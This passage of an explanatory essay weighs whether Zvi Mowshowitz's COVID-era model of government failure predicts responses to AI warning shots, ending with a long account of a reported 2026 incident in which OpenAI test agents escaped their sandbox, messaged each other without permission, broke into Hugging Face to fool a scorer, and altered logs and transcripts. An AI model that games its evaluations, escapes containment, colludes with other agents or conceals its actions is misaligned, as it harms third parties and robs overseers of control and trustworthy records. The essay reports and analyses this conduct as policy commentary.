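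The real cause is harder to establish. Mowshowitz favoured an explanation from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who guessed that Microsoft had rushed out an early version of GPT-4 with little of the usual training to beat Google. The AI researcher John Wentworth doubted that the threats were misalignment, since a model can produce threatening text without planning anything. A reader of *AI #1* on LessWrong later complained that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI had explained what went wrong. Without an explanation, outsiders could not tell whether the company had misidentified the cause or had understood it and kept quiet.

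Politicians could also misunderstand the danger. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Mowshowitz recalled that Senator Richard Blumenthal had assumed a warning about AI must be about jobs. But Blumenthal had since studied AI, and by the time of the interview Mowshowitz considered him the best senator on the subject.

### Governments that did better than he expected

Mowshowitz was surprisingly cheerful about governments for much of the interview. He said that the Biden administration had been much better on AI than he would have expected, that Congress had been remarkably nonpartisan, and that China had shown some willingness to talk. He was more optimistic than a year earlier. He was less sure about the EU's AI Act, which he had not yet read and thought could be anything from good to horrendous.

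He particularly liked President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Its most important clause, in his view, required developers to tell the government about any training run above 10^26 computing operations, slightly more than the estimate for any existing model, and to describe their safety precautions. A company could report that it was taking no precautions and still comply. He wanted Congress to go further, but he thought the order established that such projects were the government's business at almost no cost to the economy. He did not support every measure that would slow AI down. Some advocates had proposed a threshold a thousand times lower, which he thought was a serious mistake because it would have effectively required OpenAI to delete GPT-4.

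The administration acted without waiting for a disaster, which the blame-avoidance model does not easily explain. The order's small burden helps explain it, since few people had a reason to object. The repeal fits the model better. Donald Trump had promised to repeal the order, and did so on returning to office in January 2025. An official who removes a reporting rule for future AI models is unlikely to be blamed for it within two weeks. That year the introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines* reported that his estimate of the chance of catastrophe had risen slightly, and linked the rise to the US government's conduct. He was reacting to current policy, which is better evidence about AI than anything the FDA did in 2020.

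The British government drew a more hopeful lesson from COVID. On 24 April 2023 it announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. insideHPC's *UK Announces £100M for AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023) reported that the government had modelled it on the taskforce that bought Britain's COVID vaccines. At first the programme had both safety and industrial aims. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* said the taskforce would accelerate the country's capability in the technology, and that its funding was on top of £900 million for computing. When the investor Ian Hogarth became chair that June, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* put safety research first and promised that the taskforce would have the same "agility and delegated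 authority" as the vaccine team.

In *What should I ask Ezra Klein about AI policy proposals?*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, a contributor cited Mowshowitz's newsletter for the detail that the taskforce was going around the normal bureaucracy and recruiting through Google documents. The contributor wondered whether this was useful or only a start-up mentality in the wrong place. Mowshowitz called the taskforce "a big positive deal" in the 2024 interview. The government turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and it still exists as the AI Security Institute.

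Others used the vaccine effort in the same way. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Leopold Aschenbrenner compared the AI debate to the pandemic's loudest camps, one wanting endless lockdown and the other no restrictions. He credited a few capable people in influential positions with finding a better course: accelerating vaccines and relying on masks and voluntary distancing until then. He called for a similar Operation Warp Speed to make AI safe. Mowshowitz doubted in 2024 that a government could do this quickly, because money cannot instantly produce the necessary researchers and ideas. Vaccine makers had candidates within weeks of seeing the virus's genome, but AI safety has no comparable solution ready to scale up.

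### Soares and the pandemic test

In October 2022, Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the best-known argument about AI that draws on COVID. People often associate it with Mowshowitz because he and Soares belong to the same community, but their claims differ.

In early 2021 Soares was advising people in the effective altruism movement to do everything they could to make governments sensible about biological risks, as practice for AI. His test case was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly in order to study it. A pandemic had just killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. The research was often publicly funded, and he said it had little support beyond a few scientists who found it interesting. Yet by his account advocates had achieved "approximately nothing". A ban on AI would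 be harder to get, because AI has enormous commercial interests behind it and the case for expecting disaster is more abstract. He argued that if advocates could not get gain-of-function research banned after such a warning, they should not expect a warning shot to get AI banned.

Soares considered two replies. One was that AI might need only small or imprecise interventions, an argument he said he did not really understand. The other was that the movement's advisers were young and would have more influence in twenty years. He had some sympathy for this, but wanted a reason to think that sensible people would have so much more influence in 2041 than in 2021.

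The record on pandemic preparation mostly supports Mowshowitz's pessimism. The administration's Build Back Better plan included $30 billion for it, but the money was dropped during negotiations. By one estimate COVID cost the world $82 trillion in output over five years, so the $30 billion was less than 0.04% of the damage. The forum post *Pandemic apathy* quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who wrote in Vox that repeated efforts to get a serious programme through Congress "have fizzled". Congress did approve smaller sums, and manufacturers now know much more about mRNA vaccines. Spending is also an imperfect measure of preparation. Some useful reforms, such as allowing trials that deliberately infect volunteers, would have cost very little, and people who suspect that the virus escaped from a laboratory have reason to doubt that the right lesson is to spend more on virus research.

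One reader asked Soares whether restrictions on gain-of-function research within the next year would change his mind. They did not come that quickly, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work in countries such as China, and a pause on such work elsewhere until there was a new policy. The order came five years after the pandemic began and falls far short of the global ban Soares had in mind, but it suggests that he reached his conclusion too early.

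### Is one pandemic enough?

The most common reply was that COVID is a single case. One reader who accepted most of Soares's argument still kept perhaps a 10% hope of sensible action on AI, because a government is large and varied enough to fail at one task and succeed at a harder one. Another reader listed government successes, including the reaction to the 11 September attacks and the programme that secured Soviet nuclear weapons. The list also had two cases where governments acted before any disaster, the repair of computer systems before the year 2000 and the tracking of asteroids. *Warning Shots*, a later forum post, added the American response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. Congress passed a major education law within a year of the launch, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled.

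The list shows that governments can act quickly on a threat, but it is weaker evidence that they act well. Sputnik started a race, and a shock from a rival's AI could easily do the same. A defender of Soares also replied that AI is harder than anything on the list, so matching the best past performance would not be enough. On this view, COVID mattered as a test of whether advocates could make a government do better than usual.

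Countries' responses to COVID also varied widely, which is hard to explain if all institutions share one defect. A British participant came away from the pandemic thinking that influencing policy was easy, effective and neglected. Another writer listed countries that had responded well early on, and a critic objected that Australia's lockdowns had done more harm than an uncontrolled epidemic would have. The writer answered that the list covered only the first reaction. The list doesn't settle how well those countries did overall, but it does show that their governments could notice a threat and act.

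Most institutions took about two months to act on COVID, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for a virus, but one commenter thought it would be more than fast enough if AI advanced gradually and governments had several years to learn from smaller failures. The same commenter added that a gradual problem may never produce the sense of crisis that makes governments hurry. Others pointed out that masks and closed borders work against a virus, which cannot plan a way around them. Another difference could help the response to AI, since a dangerous AI might threaten a state's survival and COVID never did.

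The two sides often had different disasters in mind. The LessWrong post *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* argued that a major disaster caused by an AI lab would bring a crackdown. Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger replied that nobody knew, and that a warning shot could speed AI up or slow it down. A participant in a related discussion was thinking of an event that killed 10% to 50% of working-age people, which is far worse than a warning shot. Another argued that a company such as Google would be easy to blame, because no major political faction in the West would mind blaming it. If so, fear of blame might push officials to act.

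Soares has kept his view. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *Will there be warning shots?*, a page accompanying their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In it, they again used COVID as an example of how badly humanity handles shocks, and said that a large AI warning might bring a minimal reaction or one that backfires.

### What Mowshowitz's version needs

Mowshowitz's pessimism leaves room for governments to respond to warnings. He told 80,000 Hours that a shock would produce policy, and that which policy would depend on what was ready. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* similarly lists an available response among its criteria for a warning shot that changes policy, and notes that the response to a crisis is often made up of measures that look easy.

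Mowshowitz's argument carries over to AI only if three conditions hold. First, officials must be judged on AI as he thinks they were on COVID, by what is visible in the next few weeks. Second, the visible measure must differ from the useful one. This seems likely when a product misbehaves in public because of how the company trained it, but less likely when the useful measure is as simple as making companies report what they are building. Third, the useful measure must not be ready in time, though advocates can do something about that.

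A further premise is that the failures of 2020 came from institutions in general, but much of his best evidence concerns the FDA's power to keep products off the market. No American agency had that power over AI models in 2023, so the kind of delay that made him angriest could not happen again unless Congress gave an agency that power.

The hopeful part of his COVID model, that people react more strongly to a deadlier virus, is harder to apply to AI. Staying at home does not protect anyone from an AI system a company is training, so frightened people would have to act through governments or the companies themselves.

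## The response to the Hugging Face incident, July to December 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models when their agents got onto the internet, which the test was meant to prevent, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Most of the break-in took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company noticed unusual activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Two researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*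 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

### Mowshowitz's posts on the attack

OpenAI's own report disappointed Mowshowitz, who found little reflection in it on the company's decisions or safety culture. The METR findings astonished him. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) called them "straight up rationalist fiction, except it is real", because they matched what people who worried about AI had been predicting.

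In his next post, Mowshowitz wrote that he thought the METR findings deserved banner headlines, but he mostly found short, low-key articles in papers such as the *Financial Times*. He made partial exceptions for Fortune and Axios, and allowed that some newspapers might be preparing longer pieces. He complained about commentators who said that the attack was to be expected or was just an engineering failure. He considered OpenAI's plan a real attempt to fix the immediate problems by a company that had not understood the underlying one. He worried that OpenAI was taking the matter seriously only because its newest models were too misaligned to use (they pursued things their developers did not want). He also worried that superficial improvements would soon reassure the company.

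These complaints resemble the expectations readers already associated with him, but he did not connect them to the pandemic. He came closest when he answered Yo Shavit, who wanted companies to publish evidence of misalignment to convince even skeptics. Mowshowitz called this naive, given "the historical record of such reactions", and expected a few people to change their minds and most behaviour to stay much the same. He did not mention COVID in that answer or in his long July post on the attack, so the link is again an inference.

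Mowshowitz did not think the government was ignoring the attack, since he expected Congress and state attorneys general to ask questions, but he doubted that a smaller incident would have drawn the same attention. He acknowledged that OpenAI was making changes at substantial cost. When someone doubted that AI companies were treating the attack as a big deal, he replied that they were.

Mowshowitz favoured fairly modest remedies. He wanted designated outsiders to audit AI companies regularly and investigate serious incidents, with a legal right to do so, because investigators who need a company's permission have to worry about upsetting it. He also wanted a similar investigation at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. In his July post, *More on an internal OpenAI model hacking into HuggingFace* (2026), he had asked for a law ensuring that someone can shut down a dangerous model, better incident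 reporting, and groundwork for an international pause in case it became necessary.

Mowshowitz changed his mind about legal liability. In July he wanted either the user or the developer to be strictly liable for damage whenever an AI agent does something that would be a crime for a person. After the METR report, he thought that criminal liability would not help in this case and that civil liability mostly wouldn't either. He reasoned that the attack was clearly an accident, and that punishing companies for accidents would teach them to hide the next one. He had made a similar argument in 2023 about Facebook's study of its own users. He still wanted courts or lawmakers to settle who is liable, in case a future incident calls for penalties.

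### The case against his reading

The technology writer Jon Stokes argued that almost everything in the METR report was predictable, except perhaps the agents' attempts to alter the logs. Companies train models to get high scores, so a model that cannot solve a task honestly will look for another way. Stokes also thought METR's researchers had found the kind of thing they already believed in and were looking for.

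He was right about the agents' abilities. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's disclosure, argued that expert assessments and benchmarks had already led people to expect models capable of such an attack. It distinguished this capability from the models' choice to use it just to cheat on a test. The scale was harder to foresee. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) listed five things she had been very wrong about before joining the investigation. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately or that one had created several helpers, but in fact hundreds of unconnected agents had organised themselves. Whatever METR's bias, the main findings do not rest on its judgment alone, because OpenAI's own account describes the same cheating and unauthorised cooperation.

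Mowshowitz replied that he had expected much of this too, but that this was no comfort. If companies can foresee this behaviour and it happens anyway, they have less excuse, and there is more reason to expect it again. This seems right. Stokes's argument is a good reply to people who were shocked, but it doesn't make the next incident less likely.

Other critics objected to the language. Patel (2026) told the story for general readers in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, which describes three secret AI "civilizations" at OpenAI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thought such terms misled people. Mowshowitz defended Patel, arguing that human terms are the best available way to explain and predict what these agents do, though he was a little more cautious himself and rejected the description of the agents as a hive mind. The critics have a point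 about the grander words, because OpenAI found that agents got in each other's way and ignored each other's requests, and some refused to take part.

Anirudh Dinesh made a more practical version of the objection in Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times*. He blamed a chain of poor human decisions and wanted people to treat AI as engineering rather than mythology. Much of OpenAI's account supports him. The company had not applied its usual monitoring to these tests, and it estimated that the monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. One of its teams had noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI also found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in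 such a test when it ran them with the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get.

But human carelessness explains only why nobody stopped the agents. OpenAI traced the attack itself partly to having unintentionally rewarded increasingly complex cheating during training. Mowshowitz replied to the charge of incompetence that people will always be incompetent some of the time, so a safety plan that depends on them always being competent is a bad plan.

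The writer Michael Lind drew the opposite lesson from COVID, arguing that the danger is panic. If he is right, people should worry after a frightening incident that governments will do too much, rather than that they will deny the problem. Governments made both mistakes during the pandemic, sometimes in the same country, so it is not easy to use COVID to decide between him and Mowshowitz. There was alarm by September, but the American government had not imposed anything like a lockdown on AI by early December, so Lind's fear had not come true either.

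### Did anyone deny it?

In July, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the incident was unprecedented and "an important moment for AI safety" (*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026), although the company's president, Greg Brockman, was avoiding journalists' questions about it at the time. In August, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and for the world.

How much credit OpenAI deserves for this depends on whether it had a choice. Hugging Face had already announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had gone to law enforcement. Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI could not have kept its role quiet, and one of his readers thought it should get no credit for a forced admission. But on 20 July, when it was under much less pressure, OpenAI had told the public about a different model escaping its test environment. It also did not have to let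 METR in or publish so much detail, as Platformer pointed out in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. A company concerned only with avoiding blame over the next two weeks would probably not have invited outsiders to write a 91-page report on its failures.

Members of the public were more dismissive. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, describes the replies to a Bluesky post about the agents. Some people called the attack a marketing stunt, and others argued that software has no intentions or that the models had merely copied science fiction. The stunt theory makes little sense, because OpenAI would have been advertising that its product had broken into a business partner's systems while nobody was watching. The security expert Marcus Hutchins made a milder and more plausible charge in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt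 or Mea Culpa*, saying that OpenAI's announcement was a PR exercise first and an apology second. His complaint is about tone and does not require doubting that the attack happened.

Some people accepted the facts but played down their importance. The economist Tyler Cowen suggested the attack might be a reason to worry less, partly because nobody seemed to have been harmed. Mowshowitz answered that it had been expensive for a lot of people. Reece (2026), a blogger, objected to Senator Bernie Sanders's phrase "potentially cataclysmic results" and thought OpenAI's new safety measures were the right response. But the small amount of damage does not show how much worse the next incident could be.

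Mowshowitz's complaint about the press's silence was fairer when he made it than it looks now. In late August, Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* already ranked the episode among the most consequential shocks in the history of AI. In September, Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed discussed the risks of AI on national television (CBS News, *Abdul El-Sayed says public oversight needed on AI*, 2026). Bryant's *A.I. policy paralysis at a time of A.I. panic* (2026) described doomsday warnings as the theme of the month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that even a 0.1% risk of catastrophe was not remotely acceptable. An Anthropic researcher's resignation, with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, also contributed to this attention.

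### Disputes over the cause

Hugging Face's chief science officer, Thomas Wolf, realised almost at once that something was odd, because the intruder was looking at cybersecurity datasets rather than anything a criminal could sell. The company worked out that the attacker was not human, but did not identify OpenAI as the source. The writer Robert Wright observed that everyone had stayed calm because an American company's AI had attacked another American company. If the companies had been in rival countries, a few days of uncertainty about who was responsible could have been much more dangerous.

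Early accounts of the motive were also wrong. For about five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, most people believed that the agents had broken in to steal the answers to their test. METR found that they already knew how to get the answers. Most of the attackers were trying to learn about the automatic scorer so that they could fool it, because they wrongly believed it would check whether they had reached an answer honestly. Platformer openly corrected its earlier reporting. People corrected the error quickly because an outside team had access to the evidence. During the pandemic, by contrast, deep cleaning of surfaces continued long after there was reason to doubt that it helped.

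The underlying cause is still in dispute. OpenAI named four patterns in its models' behaviour: cheating for rewards, persisting at impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting goals from other agents. Besides tightening security, it planned to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping, and to train them to distrust unauthorised instructions. This response fits Mowshowitz's expectation less well than blaming only a faulty test environment would have.

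He objects that this trains away the particular behaviours OpenAI found and leaves whatever produced them. Greenblatt, who co-wrote the METR report, also expected AI companies to fix their problems without solving the underlying ones, and Mowshowitz feared that models would then learn to fool their developers. A model that had learned to hide its cheating would pass the same tests as one that had stopped, so developers might not be able to tell for a while whether the training had worked.

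The evidence also has gaps. Wijk and colleagues concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so they did not cover the following week, when agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Patel considered this the more worrying event. The investigators relied on AI to read much of the material and could not rule out that it had misled them. The agents had also altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team examined.

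### Rules that missed their target

The best example of a badly aimed rule predates the attack. Platformer reported that the Trump administration had required American companies to limit their models' cybersecurity abilities before releasing them. Hugging Face tried to defend itself with the leading American models, found them too restricted to help, and turned to a Chinese one. A rule meant to prevent harm had kept a useful tool from the people who needed it, much as the FDA's restrictions on COVID tests had in early 2020.

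The parallel is weaker than it first appears. Mowshowitz himself thought Hugging Face was partly to blame, because it had not applied in advance to the OpenAI and Anthropic programmes that gave trusted defenders fuller access. Nobody knows whether better tools would have stopped the attack. The limits also had a sensible purpose, since a model that is good at defending a network is usually good at attacking one. The rule was in place before the attack, so it cannot show that governments respond to an AI incident with poorly aimed regulation.

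New York had the opposite problem, a rule that was too weak. By Mowshowitz's account, the RAISE Act as the legislature passed it would have required OpenAI to report the attack. Governor Kathy Hochul changed it after lobbying by companies including OpenAI, and it now requires disclosure only for incidents that cause $1 billion in damage or 50 serious injuries. A threshold based on damage excludes most warning shots. But the cause seems to be lobbying, as in his 2025 argument about AI regulation, more than an official's fear of blame.

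After the attack, the boldest proposal in Congress was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Critics at *Reason* magazine argued that it would criminalise AI that people already use. The bill's bluntness fits Mowshowitz's prediction that governments in a crisis reach for blunt measures. But it addresses the danger he cares about most, the loss of control over advanced AI, so its problem would be that it covers too much. The bill had not become law by early December. Representative Ted Lieu was promoting a narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which is closer to what Mowshowitz had asked for.

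Antitrust law created a different obstacle. On 18 September, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Antitrust law is meant to stop companies from raising prices or restricting supply together, and a court might see a joint slowdown for safety as similar. If the suit deters companies from coordinating, it will be a good example of a rule doing harm in a situation its drafters did not foresee. But private customers brought the suit, not a regulator, and the outcome was still unknown.

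One commenter feared that governments would respond to the attack by regulating cybersecurity without addressing the loss of control. Companies also used the incident to advance their own plans. Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open tools for cyber defence, citing Hugging Face's trouble with the restricted models. Platformer saw this mainly as lobbying by companies that wanted to protect open models from regulation.

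### What the companies did on their own

Companies acted faster than Congress. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the newest models it intended to release. Its largest planned such run was still on hold in late August. It moved staff to safety and security work, and told them to halt any activity that set off the most severe alerts unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. These measures were expensive, but OpenAI used the time to repair and test the systems that had failed, so they were not a sacrifice to the gods in Mowshowitz's sense. The slowdown did not stop new releases for long. By 3 December, *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was describing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model.

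OpenAI also helped organise an open letter on AI-powered cyberattacks, which more than 100 companies signed, including Anthropic and Google. The signatories warned that the world had only a "limited window" to prepare. Better defences would help against both criminals and runaway agents, but they would not make a company's own agents less likely to attempt attacks.

In July, nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies went further in another letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to start planning for a coordinated slowdown. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Some investors replied that the leading companies were trying to use regulation to shut out competitors. That suspicion is reasonable in general, but it does not explain some insiders' tone. Clark (2026), who co-founded Anthropic,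 wrote in *Import AI 471* that the way the agents communicated and put the group first had made him much more worried about humans losing a conflict with machines.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, so it is at most an indirect response to the attack. The delay also did not bind Anthropic's competitors, so it may have given everyone else little extra time.

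| Expectation | What fits | What does not fit | Undecided in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Some commentators called the attack a stunt or played it down | OpenAI called it a warning shot and let outsiders investigate | Whether a company would admit to an attack that its victim had not reported |
| Misattribution | Early accounts had the agents' motive wrong | METR corrected the motive within weeks, and OpenAI partly blamed its own training | Whether OpenAI's changes reach the underlying cause |
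| Poorly aimed regulation | Limits on American models hampered Hugging Face's defence | Those limits came before the attack, and the proposed ban addresses loss of control | What Congress will pass, and whether the antitrust suit deters a joint slowdown |
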